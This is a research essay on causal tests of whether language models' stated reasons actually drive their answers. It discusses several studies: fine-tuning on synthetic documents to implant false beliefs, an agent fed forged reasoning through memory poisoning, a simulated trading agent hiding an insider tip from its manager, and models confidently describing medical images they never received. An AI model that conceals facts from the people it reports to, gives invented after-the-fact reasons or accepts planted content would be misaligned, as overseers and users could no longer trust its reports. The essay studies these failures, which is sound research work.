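*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends some ordinary talk of beliefs and desires in language models. Someone with a lifelong pen pal would assume that the pen pal had a mind, even if the two had never met. The paper argues that a machine that shows the same coherence and knowledge deserves the same default assumption, unless there is a specific reason to withdraw it.

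One proposed argument against crediting models with an ability is that they fail at tasks they should manage if they had it. If a student does well on their tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance level on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect cheating or memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle, but point out that a failure may have another cause. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

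They also compare hallucination with an effect in human memory. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often report, with confidence, that "sleep" was on it. The usual explanation is that the related words activate "sleep" by association. People can make this error and still remember words that were on the list. Similarly, a model that invents a clause 14 may still have represented the other twelve clauses correctly.

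Another of their examples shows that false content can also have no effect on an answer. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models often did the same. They would presumably have said "two" about Noah as well, so the false name made no difference. An answer that does not correct a false claim is therefore weak evidence that the claim influenced it.

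A different argument is that the way models came to behave as they do can be explained by causes that have nothing to do with minds. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither this argument nor the one from failures is decisive. They favour the modest position that everyday practice gives some justification for attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, though this justification is open to later correction. They recommend more caution about attributing consciousness, which has more demanding requirements. They also list other philosophers who take seriously the idea that these systems have mental states, including Goldstein and Levinstein.

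Their argument removes some obstacles to attributing beliefs to models, but it adds little evidence about why a model gave a particular answer. Models learn from much text in which people explain themselves, so training would probably teach them to give fluent reasons whether or not those reasons matched anything inside them. The default judgment is weakest when the evidence for a mental state is the model's own report of its reasons.

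### How much a causal test needs

Testing a model's stated reason requires only the weak claim that its outputs depend systematically on content that can be false, not the strong claim that it has beliefs and acts for reasons. Cummins's chess program, with its mistaken stalemate, satisfies the weak claim even if it has no beliefs.

The dependence is systematic only if it survives a change of wording and carries over into other tasks. For example, a model that interprets clause 14 as permitting subletting should also rely on that interpretation when drafting a letter to the landlord.

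The weak claim leaves open whether the model took clause 14 to *favour* its answer, and a complete account of the activations that produced the "yes" might not settle this either. Anyone who thinks that acting for a reason involves seeing something as a reason will therefore want more than the weak claim. But a weaker form of Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it still applies, because a consideration that merely supports a model's answer differs from one whose content affected it. Broersen can accept this weaker distinction and still deny that the model believes anything.

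### Training models on falsehoods

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide the most direct evidence for the weak claim. They implanted false claims in language models and measured how far the effects spread. Their main method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on documents written by another language model. For each claim, they prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background, supporting arguments and consequences. A language model used this description to write varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on one false claim at a time, using 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

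The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. One plausible claim was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after the model's original training data ended. Another was that Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022, which contradicted that data but not basic knowledge of the world. A subtle technical falsehood was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. One absurd claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

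For comparison, the researchers also tried a system prompt, which is text a model reads before the conversation starts. They had a Claude model write 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible and used the one that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, a method that directly changes selected weights in the network.

The researchers' main example is the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking about the temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or make a web page with a recipe. They also asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim, and for rough estimates of quantities the claim would affect, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response better fit the false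 claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded responses too ambiguous to judge.

Models given the false claims through a system prompt or document training used them in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the claims, though less reliably when the claims were absurd. Surprisingly, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce such effects.

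The facts about baking and gravity were the same for the original model and the trained one. The models differed because one had been trained on documents that existed but made false claims. The oven code looked nothing like the articles and textbooks in the training data, so the model was probably not repeating familiar wording. This is good evidence that false content can systematically affect a model's output.

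The evidence is weaker for claims about events after the end of the original training data, because even the untrained model often agreed with the false version. The researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so that it was more plausible that they hadn't happened. High scores on these claims are therefore weak evidence of the effect of training. The descriptions of the false worlds also included some consequences of each claim, so the models may have been trained on a few of the implications they later seemed to infer. That is less likely to explain the oven code than the answers about bakery safety.

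### Whether the models believed what they had read

Slocum and colleagues also challenged the trained models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models trained on documents mostly held on to the false claims, apart from the absurd ones, and many defended them with details from the invented world. In doing so, the models gave reasons that cited nonexistent facts, which they had learned from documents that did exist in their training data.

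Models that had read a false statement only in a system prompt often gave it up when challenged, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that these models never really believed it. But the models had used the statement in their code and estimates. False content can therefore affect what a model does even if the model drops it when questioned, and the weak claim can hold in a case where these researchers reject the strong one. So a model's retraction doesn't show that a stated reason had no effect on its earlier answer.

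More reasoning didn't help the trained models much either. The researchers varied the length and rigour of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces on six false claims, up to about 1,200 tokens. They found almost no relationship between the amount of reasoning and how often the model kept to the false claim. In one trace, Qwen wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. When the model reached a conclusion early in a trace, whether true or false, it rarely reversed it.

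One inconsistency gives Broersen's view some support. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. The inconsistency wasn't general, since most of the less absurd claims carried over from one kind of task to another. But it does mean that a model can rely on a claim in one task without relying on it in another, so a test on physics problems doesn't settle what the same model relied on when it criticised the text.

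The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions, and applied them to the implanted claims. After document training or a system prompt, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most absurd claims. The models with the system prompt abandoned the claims easily despite these results, which is a reason not to treat such a probe reading as proof of belief.

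In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 claims it hadn't been trained on. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily indicate disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could have detected that.

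The models in these experiments are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Slocum and colleagues found that the method became more effective as models got larger, but they don't assume this will continue.

### A claim about what the model believes

Training on documents can also produce behavior that fits a claim the documents label false. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a LessWrong post, describes training Qwen3-32B on documents of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The model then acted as though it believed X only when a system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The effect was smaller for harmful beliefs.

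The post also describes an earlier experiment with GPT-3, in which researchers trained the model on the information that an assistant called "pangolin" speaks German. When they later prompted it to reply as pangolin, it answered in German. In both cases the model seems to have used a description of a character to work out how that character would behave.

This makes it harder to say which content produces an action. When Qwen3 acts on X, the documents suggest that the action comes from the claim that Qwen3 believes X, which is about the model, rather than from X itself, which is about the world. The claim about the model may have started out false and become roughly true because the model trained on it. A test of the stated reason "because X" would need to distinguish these possibilities, for example by checking whether the model still relies on X when it is playing someone else. The weak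 claim holds either way, but the strong claim becomes harder to assess because it isn't clear whether the belief would belong to the model or to the character.

### Reasons a model makes up as it goes along

The warehouse agent's fridge and the lease's clause 14 did not originate the way these claims did. Slocum and colleagues gave a model tens of thousands of documents that supported one falsehood and worked out its consequences. As far as anyone knows, nobody had told the warehouse agent about a fridge in that company. A claim that a model makes up mid-task may have much less effect, or its effects may end with the next sentence.

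The system prompts are a closer comparison. They changed the model's code and estimates without changing its weights, so a false claim can affect a model's outputs just by being in the text it is reading. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily in response to information in a conversation. Once the agent had written about the fridge, that sentence was part of its input too. But someone else had written the system prompts, and the researchers had selected them for being convincing, so their effect doesn't show whether a model gives the same weight to a passing remark of its own.

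The training experiments also don't show whether a stated reason affects what the model writes next. A model trained on the false baking temperature might write "cakes bake at 450°F" and then set the oven to 450°F in its code. The training could have produced both, and the code might have been the same without the sentence. Slocum and colleagues compared models that had and hadn't learned the false claim, but they didn't test whether a trained model would write the same code with the sentence removed from its reasoning.

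## What a causal test of a stated reason must compare

Someone who asks whether clause 14 made a difference to the model's answer about subletting could have any of these questions in mind:

- Would the answer have been different if the lease had contained a clause 14 that permits subletting?
- Would it have been different if the model hadn't represented the lease as containing that clause?
- Would it have been different if the model hadn't written the sentence that cites the clause?

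Each question calls for a different *intervention*, which means setting one variable from outside and letting the rest of the process run.

### Changing the lease, the internal state or the sentence

An experimenter can find out what would have happened if clause 14 had existed by adding it to the lease and running the model again. An unchanged answer can be hard to interpret, because it could come from a model that had already taken the clause to exist or from one that ignored the lease. Adding a clause 14 that forbids subletting is more informative, because a model that still answers yes isn't following the lease on this point.

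To find out what would have happened if the model hadn't represented clause 14, the experimenter leaves the twelve-clause lease unchanged and changes the model's internal state. The question is ambiguous because the model could instead represent the lease as having no clause 14, or represent nothing about whether it has one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations depend on its internal record of a cue in the prompt, using two operations that roughly match these options. Replacing gives the relevant part of the state the value it has when the prompt contains a different cue, and erasing sets it to zero. If the value were 3 for a lease with a clause 14 and −2 for a lease without one, replacing would give −2 and erasing would give 0.

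To find out what the model would have written without the sentence, the experimenter deletes it, leaves the lease and the earlier text unchanged, and lets the model continue.

These interventions can give different results. Suppose the model misreads the lease, and the misreading produces both the sentence about clause 14 and the "yes". Correcting the internal state would change the answer, but deleting the sentence wouldn't, because the misreading would remain. Now suppose the model didn't represent clause 14 until it happened to sample the token "14", and it then relied on that number to answer. Deleting the sentence would change the answer, but altering the state before the sentence might not. A model could also follow any subletting clause it finds and, if it finds none, answer "yes" and make up a clause to match. Adding a clause that forbids subletting would change this model's answer,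 even though its made-up reason has no effect.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives definitions that separate the routes by which one variable affects another. Its main contribution is a definition of indirect effects, which researchers can't isolate by holding variables constant. The notation do(X = x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside, rather than just observing that X has that value.

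In the lease example, let X be 1 if the user's prompt is leading, such as "I'm sure my lease lets me sublet, doesn't it?", and 0 if it is neutral. Let R be 1 if the reasoning trace cites the nonexistent clause 14, and let Y be 1 if the model answers yes. P(Y = 1 | R = 1) is the share of yes answers among the runs in which the model cited the clause on its own. It can be very different from P(Y = 1 | do(R = 1)), the share when an experimenter puts the citation into every trace.

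The *total effect* of the leading prompt is the difference it makes to the average answer:

TE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

E is the average, which here is the share of runs that end in yes. Some of this effect may be *mediated* by the citation, because a leading prompt makes the model more likely to cite a clause and the citation makes it more likely to answer yes. The rest may not depend on the citation, for example if the model tends to agree with confident users.

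Pearl illustrates the distinction with sex discrimination in hiring. The direct effect of sex is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them, while the men's qualifications stayed the same. The indirect effect is how much men's hiring would change if they had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

Write Y(x, r) for the answer under prompt x and citation r, and R(x) for what the model would cite under prompt x. The *natural direct effect* (NDE) and *natural indirect effect* (NIE) are then:

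NDE = E[Y(1, R(0))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0, R(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))]

The test for the direct effect gives the model the leading prompt with the citation, if any, that it would have written under the neutral prompt. The test for the indirect effect gives it the neutral prompt with the citation, if any, that it would have written under the leading prompt.

A simpler quantity, the *controlled direct effect*, fixes the citation at the same value in every run:

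CDE(r) = E[Y(1, r)] − E[Y(0, r)]

The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing the citation blocks the indirect route and no variable can be fixed to block only the direct one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a view that accepts only the controlled direct effect, because combinations such as Y(1, R(0)) require knowing what would have happened under a treatment the person didn't get, which no physical experiment can show.

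That objection is weaker for language models, because an experimenter can run a model with the neutral prompt, save the trace, and paste it in after the leading prompt. The equivalent is impossible with a patient, who can't both take a drug and have never taken it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the leading prompt raises the chance that the trace cites clause 14 from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of answering yes depends on both the prompt and the citation:

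| | Trace cites clause 14 | Trace doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading prompt | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With the leading prompt, the overall chance of yes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. With the neutral prompt, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. The total effect is the difference, 0.52.

For the direct effect, the citation stays as common as it is under the neutral prompt:

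NDE = 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.40

For the indirect effect, the prompt stays neutral while the citation becomes as common as it is under the leading prompt:

NIE = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.12

So the leading prompt adds 52 percentage points, of which 12 run through the citation.

Someone who only read the traces would overestimate the citation's effect. Suppose half of the runs have the leading prompt. Among the runs that cite clause 14, 80% have the prompt, and the share of yes answers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Among the runs that don't cite the clause, 20% have the prompt, and the share is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. Yes is therefore 44 percentage points more common when the citation appears. But if an experimenter adds the citation to every run, the share is 0.70, and removing it from every run lowers the share to 0.50. The citation therefore adds 20 points.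 The other 24 arise because the leading prompt makes both the citation and a yes answer more common.

The citation of Clause 14 can explain why some runs end in yes and others in no, because it appears in only some runs, whereas the clause itself is absent from the lease in every run.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example because the citation adds 20 points under either prompt. Pearl shows that they need not add up in general. Suppose the chance of yes were 0.9 with both the leading prompt and the citation, 0.5 with the leading prompt alone, and 0.3 under the neutral prompt with or without the citation. The total effect would still be 0.52, but the direct effect would be 0.28 and the indirect effect would be zero. The remaining 0.24 arises only when the leading prompt and the citation occur together. The citation would still matter despite the zero indirect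 effect, because it raises the chance of yes from 0.5 to 0.9 under the leading prompt. Reporting the citation's effect under each prompt separately is therefore safer.

An average effect also doesn't show how the citation affected individual runs. The citation could raise the share of "yes" answers by 20 percentage points by changing "no" to "yes" in 20% of runs, or by changing "no" to "yes" in 30% and "yes" to "no" in 10%. *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) raises a similar problem for psychology, where findings about groups don't support inferences about individuals. Researchers can at least rerun a model many times on the same lease and prompt to estimate the citation's average effect in that case, but they still can't tell what it did in the one run that a tenant relied on.

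### Direct and indirect effects in real models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both effects by swapping reasoning between prompts. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and focused on cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they took the reasoning a model wrote with the hint, placed it after the question without the hint, and recorded how much the probability of the hinted answer rose.

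With the professor hint, this indirect effect was positive for all three small open models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was larger on two question sets for Google's Gemma 3 4B, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Meta's Llama 3 8B. So reasoning that didn't mention the hint could still transmit part of the hint's effect on the answer. But when the hint was in the question's metadata, the indirect effect for the larger Qwen-3-32B was negative, meaning the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

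These results concern the whole reasoning text. Testing whether one sentence in it had an effect would have required swapping only that sentence. The model used to judge whether reasoning mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint probably did mention it.

### A common cause of the reason and the answer

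In the worked example, the leading prompt caused both the citation and the answer, and an experimenter could see it. An internal state can also cause both without being visible. For example, a model might represent leases as generally allowing subletting, and this could produce both an invented clause and the "yes".

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the assumptions that let researchers estimate direct and indirect effects when nobody has set the variables. One is that the measured background variables account for every common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Someone reading traces can't assume this, because the model's internal state could affect both the stated reason and the output, and recording the prompt wouldn't reveal that state. Researchers can instead set the reason directly, by adding the citation to runs in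 which the model didn't write it and removing it from runs in which it did, with the same prompt in both.

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer as variables in a causal graph. It uses interventions to sort models' behavior by whether the answer depends on the instruction alone, the reasoning alone, both or neither. The reasoning could look equally sensible in all four cases.

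Study designs differ in how well they deal with common causes. Yu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of design in research on false statements in reasoning, and use the distinction to explain findings that might seem to conflict.

Some studies compare groups of traces that models wrote on their own. One study in the survey found that traces containing a wrong fact ended in a correct answer less often. Because the researchers hadn't inserted the wrong facts, harder questions might have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers. This design measures an association, like the 44 points in the worked example.

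Other studies compare complete systems. In a comparison of 12 pairs of models, some kinds of additional training improved factual answers and others made them worse. But the training data, rewards and method had changed together, so the comparison shows only their combined effect.

To support a causal claim, a controlled experiment changes one thing and measures what follows. Yu and colleagues describe one in which attackers stored forged reasoning in an agent's memory and the agent later reused it. This is direct evidence that false reasoning can have effects, but it comes from one setting and gives no estimate of how often models reuse their own mistakes. The survey proposes measuring this by planting supported, unsupported and refuted claims in a model's reasoning, varying whether anything independently corrects them, and recording which ones the model reuses.

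### Several reasons that are each enough

Suppose the trace contains the false claims that clause 14 permits subletting and that the landlord agreed by email. If either claim alone is enough for a "yes", deleting one leaves the answer unchanged because the other remains. Someone who deleted each claim separately would wrongly conclude that neither affected the answer.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this problem, which philosophers call *overdetermination*, is common in neural networks. Many components do similar work, and engineers can often remove a large part of a network without much loss in performance. The paper also describes *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it if that cause had been missing. Some parts of language models are backups of this kind, and become active when researchers disable the part that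 normally does the job.

The control is to remove the reasons together as well as separately. If the model answers yes with either claim alone and no with neither, then the clause and the email were each enough, and the yes depended on having at least one of them. This still doesn't distinguish overdetermination, in which the model relied on both in the original run, from preemption, in which it relied on only one, because both give the same results.

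The number of combinations to test in joint removal doubles with each added reason. A trace with 10 reasons has 1,024 combinations, and each needs many runs. A practical compromise is to remove all the reasons for a conclusion at once and then restore them one at a time to see which are enough. If the prompt also states a reason, as the sprint problem did in Levy and colleagues' test, the reason has to be removed there too.

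### A reason that the model restores

If a researcher deletes a stated reason and lets the model continue, the model may write the reason again. If it then gives the same answer, the original reason may have had no effect, or the rewritten one may have had the same effect.

This is a serious problem for Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, which nevertheless sets out a clear scheme for testing reasoning traces. It treats each step of a trace as a variable that depends on the question and the earlier steps. To intervene on step k, written do(sₖ = s′ₖ), another model writes a step that contradicts the original. It can do so by flipping the logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise or swapping cause and effect. The agent then continues from the altered step, and a judge model rates how similar the new answer a* is to the original answer a, from 0 to 1. The score for sensitivity to the reasoning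 is:

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A score near zero means the answer hardly changed. If the edit was strong enough and the answers were still very similar, Khanzadeh counts this as a violation of faithfulness.

The experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and flipped the logic of the first step only.

| Type of question | Average sensitivity (φ) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
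| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one run, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, but the final answer barely changed (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh calls the reasoning traces in such cases "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that knowledge stored in the model produces the answers.

The results don't establish this, because the agent generated all the later steps anew. Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original position. For general knowledge questions, answers were more similar when traces were longer, possibly because the agent had more opportunities to return to that position. If the agent restated the true premise about climate change and then answered from it, the written reasoning may have caused the answer after all. The agent's stored knowledge may also have been enough to produce the answer by itself,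 which would be a case of several sufficient reasons.

It is also unclear how many runs each percentage represents, because the paper describes 500 questions in one place and an audit of 30 traces in another. Answers vary somewhat even without an edit, so the scores need to be compared with reruns of unaltered traces. The mathematics result is perhaps the most relevant to invented facts, because a model often can't have memorised the result of a calculation, just as it can't have memorised what a stranger's lease says. Its written steps may therefore matter more in both cases.

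Looking only at the runs in which the model didn't restore the reason is not enough, because whatever made the model leave it out may also have affected its answer. The comparison would again be between groups that the researcher didn't assign. It is better to request the answer immediately after the altered step, so that the model can't write the reason again. If the experiment needs a full trace, the researcher can remove each restatement as it appears, as some resampling measures do. Neither method stops the model from reconstructing the reason internally. Requesting an early answer also changes the task, so the researcher needs to cut off the unedited trace at the same point.

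### A response to wording instead of meaning

Editing a sentence to change its meaning may also change its length, its vocabulary and how natural it looks. Eronen calls interventions that affect several variables at once "fat-handed" and thinks psychological interventions usually are. For experiments on reasoning models, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends keeping each change small and specifying what it alters and what it preserves. If an experimenter changes both the arrangement and the number of objects in a puzzle, either change could explain a different answer. Even a change that looks superficial, such as swapping the objects' colors, can affect the task if the rules depend on color.

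Several edits to a stated reason, used together, can separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its wording. A *paraphrase* changes the words but keeps the content, a *reversal* changes the content to its opposite but keeps nearly all the words, and *neutral filler* takes up the same space with irrelevant text. The table shows what a model that originally answered yes should do under four simple hypotheses. It assumes that removing the sentence usually changes the answer to no, unless the sentence has no effect.

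| Edit to the sentence | Its meaning matters | Its exact words matter | Only its length matters | It has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "The tenant may sublet under clause 14." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversal: "Clause 14 forbids subletting." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filler of equal length about the weather | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | No | No | No | Yes |

Deleting the stated reason isn't enough to distinguish the first three hypotheses in the table, and reversing it can't by itself show whether the model responds to the reason's meaning or its exact wording. The results in the last column would also occur if the reason had a sufficient substitute or the model restored it, so both possibilities need their own controls. A model may also react to edited text because the text is something it would never have written, and researchers disagree about how much this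 affects their results.

Zaman and Srivastava used a version of the filler control in cases where the reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint, replacing all the reasoning with a single "...". This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one kind of hint. The reasoning text therefore affected the answers. But "..." is much shorter than the text it replaced, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of its length.

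The same idea applies to activations inside the network. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compares the damage from altering the activations for reasoning text with the damage from altering matched activations elsewhere. In some cases it finds almost no difference, even though the reasoning looks plausible.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the wording of the reason. For example, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of an automated trader that had bought shares after an insider tip and then had to answer its manager's questions about the trade. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew about the tip and measured how strongly the model favored the answer that concealed it. He also reversed the questions, so that the honest answer was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no".

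When the manager didn't know, the preference for concealment was higher by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The differences were 59 and 25 points when the honest answer was "yes", but only 8 and 1 when it was "no". The manager's knowledge affected both models under both wordings, but a study that used only one would have badly misjudged the size of the effect.

### What the test cannot identify

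Shkolnikov's larger aim is to separate deceptive behavior from claims about what caused it. He describes four mistakes that researchers can make:

- They may treat a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made that choice.
- They may treat a false answer as the one the model preferred, when random sampling selected it.
- They may assume that a model prefers a false answer because it would mislead someone.
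- They may conclude that a model developed a deceptive strategy itself, when the prompt or the training supplied it.

The mistake about later reports matters for any reason a model gives after its answer. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text was identical in every run up to that point, so different runs couldn't contain different secret choices. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave 8 a probability of about 99.9%.

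When a choice in the text had been made at random, the models explained whatever it was. But when the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, they gave that reason. So a model can report a reason from its input or produce a suitable one for a choice made by sampling, and asking it afterwards doesn't show which it did.

Comparing a single run before an edit with a single run after it can also mislead, because sampling adds randomness. Shkolnikov asked the models factual questions about an equipment log. When the sampling settings left the false answer possible, the models gave it about one time in five, even though they could rank the true answer higher. A changed answer after one deletion might therefore be due to chance. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing probabilities or by running each version many times.

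The remaining limit is that these experiments can't identify where a reason or strategy came from. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the trader an objective and a motive for concealment with one that also told it how to conceal the tip. Adding the explicit tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models could have worked out the tactic from the first prompt's objective, but they mostly didn't behave as though they had been given it. Even if they had, the strategy might have come from their training data. Several causal histories would lead to the same results, so collecting more results of the same kind wouldn't show which one was right.

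Shkolnikov argues that this leaves the models' agency unproven. He relies on Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely fits an act and one that explains it, but he also requires the objective to belong to the system itself. That standard is demanding, since people also get many of their aims from parents, teachers and employers. An operative reason doesn't have to meet it, because its content can affect the answer wherever it came from. The claim about clause 14 may have come from the leading prompt, from other leases in the training data, or from a randomly sampled token. Removing the leading words would test the prompt's influence, but testing the influence of the other leases would probably require training another model without them.

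## Removing or replacing the cited document, image or tool

A researcher can test a stated reason by removing or replacing the document, image or tool it cites and running the model again, without altering the network or editing what the model wrote. There is no Clause 14 to remove, so these experiments usually start with things that would normally exist, such as the X-ray that goes with a question about an X-ray.

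Suppose a user asks about a rash in a photo, and the model answers, "Eczema, because the photo shows dry red patches." A researcher then deletes the photo and asks again. If the model now replies that it can't see a photo, the photo made a difference. If it gives the same answer and reason, it didn't need the photo, perhaps because other details, such as itching, were enough. It may still have needed to presume that there was a photo, and the user's message, which still mentions one, could lead it to do so.

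To test the presumption, the researcher instead leaves the photo out of both versions and changes only the text about it, for example from "see the attached photo" to "I couldn't attach the photo". Any difference between the answers then comes from that change in the text.

### Images that models never received

*Mirage*, a 2026 Stanford University study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, made both kinds of comparison. It defines a "mirage" as a confident description of an image that isn't there. It distinguishes this from a hallucination, in which the model adds false details to a task it has otherwise understood, because a mirage starts from a false assumption about what the user has provided.

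In one study, researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them to models without the images. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate, the share of responses that did neither, averaged more than 60% across models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. This may be slightly too high as a measure of how often models described images they had not received, because a confident answer that described no image would also count.

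The models described the missing images in specific detail. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and cited the kidney's filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited branching fibres. Both models named the tissue before citing these features, so the features were post-hoc explanations unless they had already appeared in a reasoning trace. GPT-5's report on a missing chest X-ray listed the findings first, so they could have influenced its conclusion.

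Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and failures to diagnose combined, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompts falsely told the model that an image was attached, using the line "number of image attachments: 1", which imitates what software adds for a real attachment.

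The researchers then measured how much benchmark scores depend on images by running Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with and without them. Three of the benchmarks cover general subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and the others cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

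The mirage score doesn't subtract what a model would get by guessing. The VQA-RAD questions have yes or no answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. If a model got 80% with images and 50% without, its mirage score would be 63% even though it had only guessed when the images were missing.

The paper gives exact figures for three models on three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without images, calculated from the paper's counts, and then with images.

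| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 47.9 / 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 / 63.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 49.6 / 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 / 68.8 | 37.9 / 77.8 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

Without images, the models still scored much higher than they would have by guessing, which would score about 20% on the two benchmarks with five options and 25% on MMMU-Pro. Adding images improved every model's score on every benchmark. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was always greater than the extra accuracy the images added, but there are two exceptions in these figures, both for Gemini 3 Pro. Images added 37 points to its score of 32 on MicroVQA and 40 points to its score of 38 on MedXpertQA-MM.

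A model can score highly from the text of the questions alone. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On questions it hadn't been trained on, it beat the leading multimodal models, as well as radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of X-rays it couldn't see. Its answers must have come from the wording of the questions and options and from patterns in the benchmark. The larger models could have used similar cues, but this experiment doesn't show that they did.

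### Whether the presumed image drove the answers

Asadi and colleagues next compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 questions without images. In *mirage mode*, they used the ordinary prompt, which refers to the image as if the user had attached it. In *guess mode*, they added that the image had been removed and asked the model to give its best guess and its reason. The model was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode on 23 of the 30 subjects, did better in guess mode on five, and tied on two.

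They infer that the model works in at least two ways, and that when it behaves as though there is an image, it constructs a plausible description and uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. If so, the false presumption that there is an image affects the model's answers and raises its score. But an instruction to guess could also make a model more cautious. It might give the most common answer instead of following a weak cue, whether or not it presumes there is an image.

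The two modes can't separate these explanations, because the added text changed both things at once:

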